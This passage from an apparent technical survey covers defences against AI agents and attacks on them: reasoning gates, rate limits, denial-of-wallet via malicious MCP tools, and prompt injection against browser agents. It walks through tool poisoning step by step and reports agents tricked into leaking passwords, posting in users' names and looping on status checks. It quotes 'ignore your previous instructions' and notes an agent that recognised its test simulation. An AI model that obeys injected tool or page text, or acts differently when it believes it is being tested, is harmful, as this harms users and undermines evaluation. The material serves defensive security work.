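A site can also require an amount of work, c, for each visit. An attacker who wants N visits must then do N × c work in total, and splitting the visits among more identities, which defeats ordinary rate limits, doesn't reduce it.

Proof of work applies this idea by making the visitor's computer solve a mathematical puzzle before the page loads. Fayolle and colleagues found that one such system, Anubis, stopped simple scraping programs, which could not run the puzzle, but none of the six web agents. Its purpose is to make each visit take more computation, so this does not mean it failed. The extra computation is small for a single visit, though, and attackers with graphics processors or a botnet can easily solve such puzzles in bulk.

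Kumar and colleagues instead aim the charge at the language model, which every agent needs and which is expensive to run. Their reasoning gate is a written puzzle that takes several steps of reasoning and general knowledge to solve. The site generates puzzles in advance from random pairs of a word and a subject area, shows one or more to the visitor, and checks the answers at almost no cost. They set four requirements for such a gate:

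- Puzzles must cost much more to solve than to create and check.
- The site must be able to produce billions of different ones.
- Attackers must not be able to solve them cheaply with a web search, a standard solving program or low-paid workers.
- Legitimate users and agents with small models must still be able to get in.

In tests, solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. A Browser Use agent needed between two and five minutes to pass all the gates on a test website, and another agent passed the gate on an MCP server within 17 seconds. People took 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles. A site would therefore have to work out which visitors are agents before showing them the gates, which brings back the detection problem.

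The ratio of 9.2 is also modest for a defence against mass scraping. It compares the attacker's cost with the site's, but does not show whether that cost would deter an attacker who values the data. The experiments used 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3, and the attacker's cost falls when models become cheaper or solve the puzzles with less text. Honest agents pay as well. If the carrier put such a gate on its tracking page, the support assistant could spend several minutes and a noticeable sum on each parcel, and it would have no sure way to tell a genuine gate from a page meant to waste its budget.

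### Graduated limits in place of blocking

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that sites should limit agents' request rates instead of blocking them. They say an agent acting for a person should have the same right of access as that person. They propose that each request include standard lines stating which agent is visiting, whom it represents and what it intends to do, and that sites publish their rules for different purposes in a file called agents.txt.

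The carrier could apply this idea by allowing unknown visitors 10 requests a minute per address and signed agents 60 a minute, shared among all of an operator's agents. If an agent acts for a logged-in customer, the carrier could count its requests against the customer's account. An honest operator would then gain by signing, whereas it loses under blanket blocking. The company with 20 support agents would receive one allowance large enough for its work, and the carrier would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

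This proposal for how the web should work is supported more by arguments about principle and incentives than by trials. One difficulty is that an agent can work all day and much faster than its user, so equal access for each person could still mean far more traffic. Another is that an agent's claim to represent a particular customer is weak evidence unless the customer's own login supports it, and the claim reveals to every site who sent the agent.

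Graduated limits would not restrain an attacker who uses 500 addresses in the lowest tier, because together they could still send 5,000 requests a minute. But graduated limits could make the remaining defences easier to apply. If most legitimate agents signed their requests, the carrier could reserve fingerprinting and puzzles for unsigned traffic, and the support assistant could look up parcels without solving a puzzle first.

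## Running up costs without breaking the limit

Graduated limits still count requests, but the cost of a request can vary enormously. A support email counts as one message whether the assistant answers it in five steps or forty, while the company pays its model provider for every step, by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word on average. An attacker can therefore run up the company's bill without exceeding the limit, which is called denial of wallet.

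### Why long tasks cost disproportionately more

Providers charge for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). A model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the whole context again, with every earlier tool call and result. Suppose the first call reads c tokens and each call adds s tokens to the conversation. The second call then reads c + s tokens, the third c + 2s, and so on. Together, k calls read

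kc + sk(k − 1)/2

tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, but the second grows roughly with its square. The table uses c = 2,000 and s = 500.

| Model calls | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, if reread text costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 42,500 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 135,000 | 23,850 |
| 40 | 470,000 | 66,350 |

Making forty model calls instead of five multiplies the number of calls by 8 but the amount read by about 31. Even a limit on model calls would therefore capture only part of the difference in cost, and a limit on incoming mail would not reflect it at all.

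The last column shows the effect of prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the text at the start of a call and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. The one-tenth price is an illustration, and the column assumes that every earlier token is still in the cache. Under those assumptions, forty calls cost 13 times as much as five. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared agent sessions with and without caching at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found statistically significant savings for all four models tested. Caching reduces the squared term but does not remove it, and it does not discount the model's output.

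An attacker can raise the bill by making the model write more, making each tool result longer, or making the agent take more steps. Researchers tested an attack of each kind in 2026.

### Making the model write more

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned harmless MCP servers into malicious ones by editing only the text that the model reads. The tool keeps its name and eventually returns the right answer, but first the server takes the model through a series of stages, each of which requires it to fill in a long, useless argument. If the model shortens the argument, the server returns an error and the stage starts again. An automated search refined the wording until models reliably completed every stage. Reasoning gates also run up costs for visiting agents, but they do so openly and to protect a site.

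The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Under attack, the models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per query. Mistral Large had the largest increase, 658 times, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was about 66 times. These ratios measure output tokens, not money, and the largest is so high in large part because the model's normal answer was very short.

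The agents still gave correct answers in 76% to 96% of the attacked queries, compared with 84% to 100% without the attack. An owner who checked only the answers would see little wrong. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because nothing in the text was offensive or off-topic. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work running on the same machines.

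These tests all ran in a simulator based on an open-source agent, with canned tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. Real products may end such a conversation early or give the model other tools to use instead.

### Making the model read more

A tool can also raise the cost by returning too much text. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that returns a plausible result, some padding and a reason to call again. The agent's software keeps each result in the conversation, so the victim pays for it again on every later call. In the formula, the attacker increases both s and k. Variants of the attack started with small results and enlarged them later, spread the calls over several tools, or adjusted the size of the results to stay below a suspected limit.

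Across 243 runs on six model families, the most extreme session read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first call. This ratio is a poor guide to ordinary agents because each session began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. An assistant that started with 2,000 tokens would have to read about 28.6 million to reach the same ratio.

Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the median cost was $0.72 and the highest was $3.40, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. Some attacks ended too early to do damage. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the simplest version ended within two turns, but when the attack grew gradually, the agent kept going and read far more.

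Deleting old results would remove much of the cost but can also break the task. Zhang and colleagues used two providers to run 12 tasks that needed earlier results. When the software deleted those results, the agent completed only 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. When ordinary code replaced them with short summaries of the facts, the agent completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On another set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarizing it, after caching discounts.

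The experiments did not use a commercial agent product. Zhang and colleagues did not release their code or data, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiments.

### Making the agent check again

A tool can keep an agent busy without lying or returning padding. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a business service that charges a flat subscription and pays for its agent's model calls itself. The attacker is a customer who is allowed to submit tools for the agent to use, and submits one that truthfully reports whether a background process, such as synchronizing a staff directory, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the synchronization is complete before stopping. If colleagues keep updating the directory, the synchronization never finishes, and the agent keeps checking.

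In one test, the agent normally needed five tool calls to create a channel and post a welcome message. With the added tool and request, it made 200, the most the test allowed. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the largest increase in any test, making nearly 94 times as many requests. Across five sets of business tasks, the average increase was about 10 times, ranging from 4 times for Sonnet 5 to 19 times for Qwen3.8-27B.

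A controlled experiment with Qwen separated the effects of the request to confirm and the ongoing updates. Without the request, the agent never used the new tool. With the request but no ongoing updates, it checked once and stopped. With both, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and ran out of turns. When the updates stopped after the first ten, it finished normally after 37 calls.

The bill rose less than the number of calls might suggest. In a comparison with earlier attacks, the median run processed 8.7 times as many tokens as normal. If reread text is counted only once, as though caching made repeats free, the figure falls to 1.62 times. Status replies are short, so each adds little to the conversation, and most of the extra reading is text that a cache could already hold. The actual cost increase lies between the two figures, depending on the provider's discount for cached text.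 Each check also puts load on the business service, which caching at the model provider does not reduce.

Reviewing the tool on its own is unlikely to catch this attack. Five scanners flagged none of 22 such tools, and of two research detectors, one flagged three and the other flagged one. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks themselves and simulated the background updates. Several of their headline ratios compare the highest count under attack with a typical run without the attack, so they overstate the usual effect. Their measure of success also ignored the request to wait for synchronization, although a user who wanted that confirmation would expect some checking.

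The agent's software could instead use ordinary code to check the status at fixed intervals and call the model again only when the status changes or a deadline passes. This would remove the repeated model calls, but Yu and colleagues did not test it.

### Overruns without an attacker

Agents also run up large bills through ordinary faults. For *Token Budgets* (2026), the independent researcher Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed reports of overspending between 2023 and 2026. In one, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in how the program shortened long conversations. The largest loss was about $2,150, by a single user of another project.

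He sorted these reports, along with 47 related feature requests and acknowledged design gaps, by cause. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 of the 110 entries, followed by failures to show users what they were spending, with 22. In 11 entries, an agent had delegated work to several sub-agents that spent from the same budget. A second person who classified the entries agreed only moderately with these categories, so the counts are approximate.

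The catalogue shows that overspending recurs in many independent projects, but it does not show how often, because Khan selected projects partly for signs of it. He found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, which is unsurprising because users rarely report overruns that were prevented. Some developers fixed the fault within a day or two of the report.

An owner often cannot tell from the bill alone whether a fault or an attack caused the extra spending. A spending cap helps in both cases, and also when a thief uses a stolen key. METR's case involved a stolen key, but no cap was possible.

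### When to check the budget

A spending cap works only if the software checks the cost before each call. Khan ran an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Three common frameworks limited the number of turns, and two other tools added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. A turn limit does not measure money, and a tool that adds up costs afterwards can detect an overrun only once the provider has charged for the call.

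Before each call, Khan's own program estimates the highest possible cost, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. It never exceeded the budget in 30 runs, but he ran the agent with its randomness turned off, so the runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. A separate test with 160 more varied runs also had no overspending. A four-line counter that made the same reservation did equally well with a single agent, so the benefit comes from checking in advance rather than from his particular software.

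When an agent delegates work, all the calls that result from one request need a shared budget. Otherwise, an agent with ten sub-agents can spend ten times the cap. Khan tested three sub-agents that shared a budget of 0.06 cents, enough for two calls but not three. In all 30 runs, all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three went ahead. When the software let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money, the total stayed within the budget in every run.

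A careful estimate reserves more than a call usually costs, so it can block calls that the budget allows. With the lock in place, only one of the three sub-agents could run, although the budget would have covered two. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, though he also built tighter ones. Costs are harder to estimate for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not cover. For these models, he recommends the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control.

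### What caps do to legitimate work

The table brings together the main measurements of how these defences affect attacks and honest tasks.

| Defence | Effect on excess spending | Legitimate work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap or call limit per session (Zhou and colleagues) | Bounded the cost, but most attacks still ran up to the cap | Not measured |
| No more than five rounds of tool calls in a row (Zhang and colleagues) | Part of a combined defence that stopped all 41 recorded attacks | All 60 runs of workflows with 8 to 12 steps |
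| Detector for sudden growth in the conversation (Zhang and colleagues) | First to react in 40 of the 41 attacks | 2 of 1,050 harmless runs |
| Fixed spending cap of $0.10 (Zhang and colleagues) | Part of the same combined defence | 9 of 24 workflows |
| Cap that rises to $0.16 after verified progress (Zhang and colleagues) | Not tested separately against attacks | 0 of 24 workflows |
| Reservation before each call, $0.05 in total (Khan) | No overspending | 18 of 40 tasks |

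The limit on consecutive calls was the most disruptive because it treated long jobs the same way as loops. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that restricts further calls only when the conversation is also growing suspiciously. The new rule stopped none of the 60 runs, but they had designed it using those same workflows. The spending cap still stopped 7 of the 60 runs.

The growth detector seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, but it reacts when a tool returns a large amount of text, so an attacker can evade it by keeping each result small. The OverServe status replies would probably pass for this reason. Zhang and colleagues built several artificial sessions that stayed below the detector's threshold, and the other limits stopped them all, at a cost of at most $0.105 each. Most of their tests, however, replayed recorded attacks, which cannot adapt when they meet a limit.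 Their defence intervened in 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's size limit ended the other two.

The rising cap releases more money only when ordinary code confirms that the agent has reached a milestone. The agent completed 22 of 24 tasks with it, compared with 13 under the fixed cap, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. The experiment did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, which is simpler and might have let just as many legitimate tasks finish. The advantage of milestones should be that they withhold the extra money from an attacker, but the experiment included no attacks. The company also has to define milestones that code can check, which is easy for finding an order but not for understanding a complaint.

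Most of Khan's 18 refusals happened because the budget was too small for the work. The 22 completed tasks cost $0.0404, which suggests that all 40 would have cost about $0.07. The unspent cent would have paid for roughly five more tasks at the average price, but the program refused them because it had to allow for the worst-case cost.

The call limits in these tests apply to whole sessions, not to individual tools. A separate cap for each tool would sooner stop a single tool that triggers too many calls, but one version of Zhang and colleagues' attack spreads its calls over several tools to evade such caps. A per-tool cap is therefore useful only alongside a cap for the whole task.

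### Combining caps with rate limits

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, and in many by Yu and colleagues, the agent used its entire allowance. Owners should therefore assume that an attacker can make each request cost as much as the cap allows. The greatest possible loss is the number of requests multiplied by the cap per request.

Suppose the company accepts mail from each sender at the rate the carrier allows for tracking requests, up to 610 in the first hour, and caps spending on each task at $0.10. One sender can then cost the company at most $61 in that hour, but 500 senders could cost it $30,500.

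A daily spending cap for the whole service limits the total cost, but an attacker can use it up and shut out genuine customers, as with a single rate limit shared by a whole website. The company could reduce the harm by reserving part of the budget for known customers or passing new mail to staff when the money runs out.

Spending alerts give a person the chance to intervene before that happens, but they do not stop any spending, and an alert based on bills that arrive hours later may come too late. None of these four studies measured how quickly people respond to alerts or how many of the alerts are false alarms. Many entries in Khan's catalogue concern costs that the software did not show, which suggests that owners at least need to see their spending as it happens.

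## Manipulating the pages and tools an agent relies on

A spending cap limits what a malicious tool can cost a company, but it does not check whether the tool's output is true. An agent sees the outside world only through the pages it opens and the tools its software offers. Anyone who can alter either can change what the agent does, even if every credential stays secret and no limit is exceeded.

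### What an agent sees on a page

A browser turns each web page into a tree of elements, such as headings, links and form fields, called the document object model (DOM). An agent's software can copy the text of this tree into the model's context. It can also take a screenshot for a vision model to interpret, or read the accessibility tree, a simplified list of elements and their labels that browsers produce for blind people's screen readers. Many agents combine these methods. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Web*, a study of attacks on browsing agents, that combining them helps the agent understand the page but also gives an attacker more ways in.

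| What the agent reads | What it can miss | Where an outsider's text can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the DOM | Images and adverts that appear only as pictures | Comments, reviews, text that human visitors cannot see |
| Screenshot | Anything outside the visible part of the page | Any visible text, including text inside an image |
| Accessibility tree | Layout and visual context | Labels and the alternative text that describes images |

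A single web page may combine text from several sources, such as a shop's product description, customers' reviews and an advertiser's banner. A human visitor can tell these apart by their position and design, and gives a stranger's review less weight than the shop's checkout instructions. Much of that context disappears when software copies the page into one stream of text. The model then has to judge from the wording alone, and a comment that imitates a system notice can look just like a real one.

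Pages can also change while the agent is deciding. By Zhao's figures, the model takes half a second to two seconds to respond, and longer if it reasons at length, while the page's scripts keep running. A screenshot agent clicks at a pair of coordinates, so the click lands on whatever is there when it arrives. If a script has moved a "confirm" button to where "cancel" was, an agent trying to cancel will confirm instead. An agent that works from the DOM selects an element rather than a position, but a script can change what the element does without changing its label.

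Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. It also affects connections to tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that DNS rebinding can redirect a request after the software has checked its destination.

### The 2024 pop-up experiment

In an early experiment, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) measured how easily a misleading image on the screen could distract an agent. An attacker could place such an image by buying advertising space or exploiting a fault in a website. Experienced users would normally ignore it.

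The researchers ran agents based on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks from two existing benchmarks. Their software added a pop-up to the agent's view wherever there was room. By default, each pop-up had a prompt to click, an "OK" label, and a headline that summarized the user's request. If the agent clicked the pop-up, the software ignored the click and the task continued.

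The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Averaged over all combinations of model and benchmark, their task success rate fell from about 35% to about 18%, a relative drop of 47%. This drop understates the danger, since a real click could open a malicious site or start a download.

The 86% figure also depends on the generous assumption that the attacker knows what the user asked for. The researchers tried two alternatives on one model per benchmark. The table gives the share of steps in which the agent clicked.

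| Headline of the pop-up | Desktop tasks, screenshot only | Desktop tasks, screenshot with tagged elements | Web tasks, screenshot with tagged elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| False virus alert | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| Guess at the request from the screen's content | 54% | 34% | 8% |

Agents that also received the elements as text mostly resisted the virus alert in the web tasks, while the screenshot agent tended to click it before starting on the user's request. A headline that matched the request worked in all three settings.

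Simple defences helped little. Telling agents in their standing instructions to ignore pop-ups did not solve the problem. Replacing the "OK" label with "ADVERTISEMENT" cut the screenshot agent's click rate from 93% to 67%, and had less effect in the other two settings. All the models tested now have successors, so these rates are out of date, but later attacks also succeed by appearing relevant to the user's task.

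### Comments that pass for instructions

Shapira and colleagues' main technique, which they call task-aligned injection, disguises an attacker's instructions as help with the user's task. For example, a comment might claim that the page is out of date and recommend a newer version. This is less obviously an attack than "ignore your previous instructions." The technique works best when the user's request is open-ended, because the agent then plans the steps itself.

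The researchers built a travel website with a comment section and posted malicious comments, some as text and some as images. They then gave four agents ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a page. The damage varied with where the agent's browser ran and what it could reach.

| Agent | Where its browser runs | What happened in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | An extension in the user's own browser, with the user's logins | Joined a video meeting with the camera on; sent a saved Facebook password to the attacker; posted a false confession on Twitter |
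| Browser Use | A fresh browser on the user's machine | Read a local system file and sent it to the attacker |
| OpenOperator | An isolated remote machine | Reloaded a page for several minutes until it crashed |
| OpenAI Operator | A remote machine that can keep logins the user provides | Posted an embarrassing comment; moved to another website; summarized the wrong city |

In the meeting example, the agent's stated reasoning was that joining would get it a better summary. Reported success rates ranged from 80% to 100% across the nine types of attack. The researchers wrote the comments and ran the website, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

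The harm an attack can do should still depend on the agent's access as models change. An agent without the user's logins cannot post in the user's name, whatever it reads. False summaries and redirections need no special permission, and they worked on the isolated agents too. The false customs notice on the parcel-tracking page is an attack of this kind.

Operator usually asked for confirmation before it submitted anything. When the user asked it to handle the task "end-to-end" while he was away, it treated posting a comment as part of the task and did not ask first. If a model decides when to ask for confirmation, a user's ordinary wording can lead it to skip that step.

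### Success rates for browser agents in 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares several Anthropic models as browser agents without additional safeguards.

| Model | With extended thinking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not compared |
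| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Sonnet 5 resisted these attacks better than larger models in the same family, so more capable models are not always safer. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably more vulnerable but had almost no effect on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Products usually add safeguards around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own software, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could still have produced this result by chance. Real attackers will also look for scenarios the test left out.

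Earlier figures from Anthropic suggest that safeguards can matter as much as the choice of model. Its researchers tested the company's browser extension with an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines known injection techniques, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4, an older model, the rate fell from 13.8% to 2.0%.

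Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, a single attempt against an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. One reason for the difference, according to Anthropic, is that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click and download, and an attacker who gains influence over it can exploit each of these actions.

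Repeated attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within 100 would have been about 99%. Even so, an attacker whose comment sits on a popular page gets a new attempt every time an agent visits, without any extra work.

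These tests differ in their attackers, tasks and counting methods, so comparing figures from different tests is not a sound way to rank models.

#### What outside researchers found

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across several sites has to cross this boundary. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington test of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of the browsers, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

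Researchers at LayerX, which sells browser security software, built a page that poses as a game whose rules require the agent to break its own safety rules (Harper, 2026, *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, such tricks worked on browsers including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

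These results are compatible with the low attack success rates in system cards, because a browser that resists 99% of attacks still counts as vulnerable in a test that needs only one success. LayerX and PromptArmor sell protection and benefit from alarming results, while developers benefit from reassuring ones. The developer's rate gives an owner a better idea of how often a common attack will work, but the outside tests show that a determined attacker can still succeed.

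A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how engineers test the browsing agent in Chrome on thousands of simulated websites. In early trials, the agent recognized the simulation from its unusual test addresses. The engineers now let the agent request a site's real address, such as YouTube's, and divert the connection to a simulated copy. A test without such precautions may overstate how cautious an agent will be on the real web.

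### Names, descriptions, parameters and responses

A model learns about its tools through text. The operator of a tool server writes each tool's name, description and list of parameters, as well as the response to every call. An attacker who runs a server, or takes one over, can misuse any of these.

Tool poisoning uses the description. Suppose the company connects the support assistant to a dishonest parcel-tracking server. The attack then takes these steps:

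1. The host asks the server for its list of tools and copies every description into the context.
2. One description explains the tracking tool honestly, then adds that mail about parcels must also go to a certain outside address.
3. A customer asks about her order, and the model writes a reply with the company's own mail tool.
4. The model adds the extra recipient, because the description presented this as a rule.

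The model may never call the tracking tool, so a log of its calls would show nothing unusual. The attack works because the host puts the text from all servers into one context.

An operator can also exploit a tool's parameters. If a tracking tool has a field for customer details, supposedly for verification, the model may fill it with whatever its context contains. Agents readily complied when Zhou and colleagues altered tools to run up costs, filling in long, pointless arguments because the tools' text required them.

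HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* names two further threats. The first is tool shadowing, in which a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tool. If both servers offer a tool for sending mail, the model has little except names and descriptions to choose by, so the attacker can write a more attractive description to get its tool chosen. The second is a server changing its tools after the user has approved them, so the model may read a different description from the harmless one the user saw. A remote server's operator can do this without the user installing anything.

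A tool's response can mislead an agent without any hidden instruction, just as the false customs notice does on a page. A tool's code can also search the user's machine for secrets, as in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

Code scans miss attacks that exist only in text, such as those in most of the skills that Wu and colleagues flagged. Safety monitors missed nearly all of the attacks by Zhou and colleagues' altered tools. Marketplaces also seem to offer little protection. In 2026, the security company OX Security submitted a harmless test entry that imitated a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, the directories where developers find servers, and nine accepted it. The test covered only the registries' checks on new entries, so it does not show how many existing entries are malicious.

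### The dispute over MCP connection settings

The registry test was part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, which set off a dispute with Anthropic over how the protocol starts its servers. A client can run an MCP server as a program on its own machine and communicate with it over standard input and output (stdio). The connection settings must then name the program and its arguments. According to OX Security, the official software libraries run whatever command the settings contain. If the command does not start an MCP server, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run.

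This causes no harm if the machine's owner writes the settings, since the owner could run the same command directly. The danger arises when somebody else can write them. OX Security found several ways this happens:

- Some hosted services let customers configure MCP servers. On one of them, the web page offered only remote connections, but the service behind it also accepted a local one, which let a customer run commands on the company's machines.
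- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, accepted such settings without a login. The researchers found more than 900 copies of it open to the internet.
- Flowise, a similar tool, permitted only certain programs, but one of the permitted programs could start others.
- In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent could edit the file that holds the connection settings. A prompt injection could therefore add an entry, which ran without any further action by the user.

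OX Security ran commands on six live platforms. It also estimated that the flaw affects software with over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 server instances. These totals measure how widely the libraries have spread, and are far larger than the number of systems where a stranger can write the settings. A single project may download a library many times. The company's table of formal vulnerability entries (CVEs) lists ten products, two of them under the same number, and marks three as patched.

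Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that the researchers had raised the issue with Anthropic repeatedly since November 2025. They suggested that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, the library could require the developer to set an explicit "unsafe" option before it would run an arbitrary command.

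Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour expected. Its reason, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, was that the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change", which the user can refuse. The company later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio connections, and said that developers were responsible for securing the code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, could not be expected to discover the danger individually.

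The Model Context Protocol's security policy takes a position close to Anthropic's. It treats a malicious local server as outside the protocol's protection, because running a program already lets it execute code, and warns that stdio "is not a sandbox".

Each side is right about some of the cases. On a developer's own computer, approving a local server means approving a program, and a library cannot tell a good program from a bad one. OX Security itself says that Windsurf was the only code editor it examined where the attack needed no action from the user. Anthropic's reply fits the other editors but not Windsurf. It also doesn't fit the hosted services, where a stranger writes the settings and the machine's owner has no chance to approve them. Those services made a serious mistake of their own by running commands from strangers, but a library that required an explicit "unsafe" option would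 have warned their developers as they made it.

The Flowise case shows that the proposed list of commands would have to specify each program's arguments as well as its name, because a permitted program may be able to start another.

Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that the US National Security Agency described stdio as a structural risk in its May 2026 guidance, and again in a June joint advisory with the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

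### Pinning and signing tool definitions

A host can protect users against later changes to a tool's definition by pinning it. When the user approves the tool, the host stores a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description and parameters. The host recomputes the hash at every later connection and, if the result differs, withholds the tool until the user approves the new version.

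To counter imitation, a tool's publisher can sign its definition and the host can verify the signature, much as a website verifies an agent's signed requests under Web Bot Auth. A malicious server can copy a trusted tool's name and description, but it can't produce the publisher's signature for its own definition. The host can also show the model which server each tool comes from, so that the model can tell two mail tools apart.

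Neither measure lets the host check whether the definition was honest in the first place. A poisoned description stays poisoned when pinned, and a dishonest publisher can sign it. The server can also start returning false responses without changing the definition. Honest developers revise their descriptions too, and users who must approve every revision may stop reading the requests.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a threat list from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, has a separate category for missing integrity and verification controls. MCP working groups deal with server identity, the origin of published servers, and interceptors, which can enforce security decisions while an agent runs.

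The protocol's *Security Best Practices* already sets firmer rules for local servers. A client that offers one-click installation must show the complete command, warn that it will run code on the user's machine, and wait for explicit approval. The document also recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network. If the user cannot judge the command, the sandbox offers more protection than the approval step, because it limits the damage even when the user approves a harmful command.

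### Protecting the agent from the page

Software can close most of the gap between the model viewing a page and clicking on it by rechecking the target just before the click. It compares the label, function and destination of the element at the chosen position with what the model saw. If they differ, it cancels the click and shows the model the new page. Comparing whole pages would interrupt work on those that change constantly, such as a live auction, so the software should compare only the target. The check does not help against a page that was false from the start, and none of Shapira and colleagues' nine attacks relied on timing.

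Most attacks on browser agents work through the page's text, so many developers try to separate it from the user's instructions. The software can put page content between markers and state in the standing instructions that nothing between them is a command. Browser Use lacked such a warning when Mudryi and colleagues attacked it. But this boundary exists only in text, and the model may still follow instructions inside it. In the pop-up experiment, a warning did little to protect the models of 2024. Opus 5's much lower rates suggest that developers can make a model more resistant, though its system card does not identify the training or design change behind the improvement.

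Shapira and colleagues also assess several controls outside the agent's own model:

| Control | What it can stop | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User confirms sensitive actions | Clearly risky steps, such as switching on the camera | A redirection that looks helpful may not trigger a request |
| Restricted sites, files and browser settings | Theft of local files, visits to the attacker's site | Tight restrictions also block legitimate tasks |
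| Detector for injected instructions | Known attack wording | Attackers can rephrase; the check adds delay |
| Limit on the number of steps, adjusted to the task | Endless loops and unexpected detours | One harmful step fits within any limit |

They also suggest using a second model to compare each proposed action with the user's original request. That model would have had good reason to flag a video meeting in the middle of a summary. It would have more trouble catching a visit to a "newer version" of the same page, because that looks consistent with the request.

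### Narrower interfaces for agents

A website designed for people exposes far more text and possible actions than an agent needs. A service can offer agents a separate interface with a few well-defined operations. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) measured how well such an interface protects against faults in the service behind it.

The researchers collected 44 known vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications, including online shops and WordPress plug-ins, and built three agent interfaces for each application. The interface designers worked only from legitimate uses and never saw the vulnerability reports, so they could not tailor an interface to a particular fault. The researchers then tried each attack directly, with a script using the new interface, and with a commercial agent using the same interface. After every attack, a separate program checked the application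 for the harm, because an agent's claim of success is not reliable evidence.

The attacker here is a malicious user who gives the agent harmful requests. Prompt injection by a third party was outside the study.

| Interface design | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Legitimate workflows available | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for each documented operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 89% |
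| One tool for each business task, with limited arguments | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 82% |
| One tool that accepts a question in plain language | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 41% |

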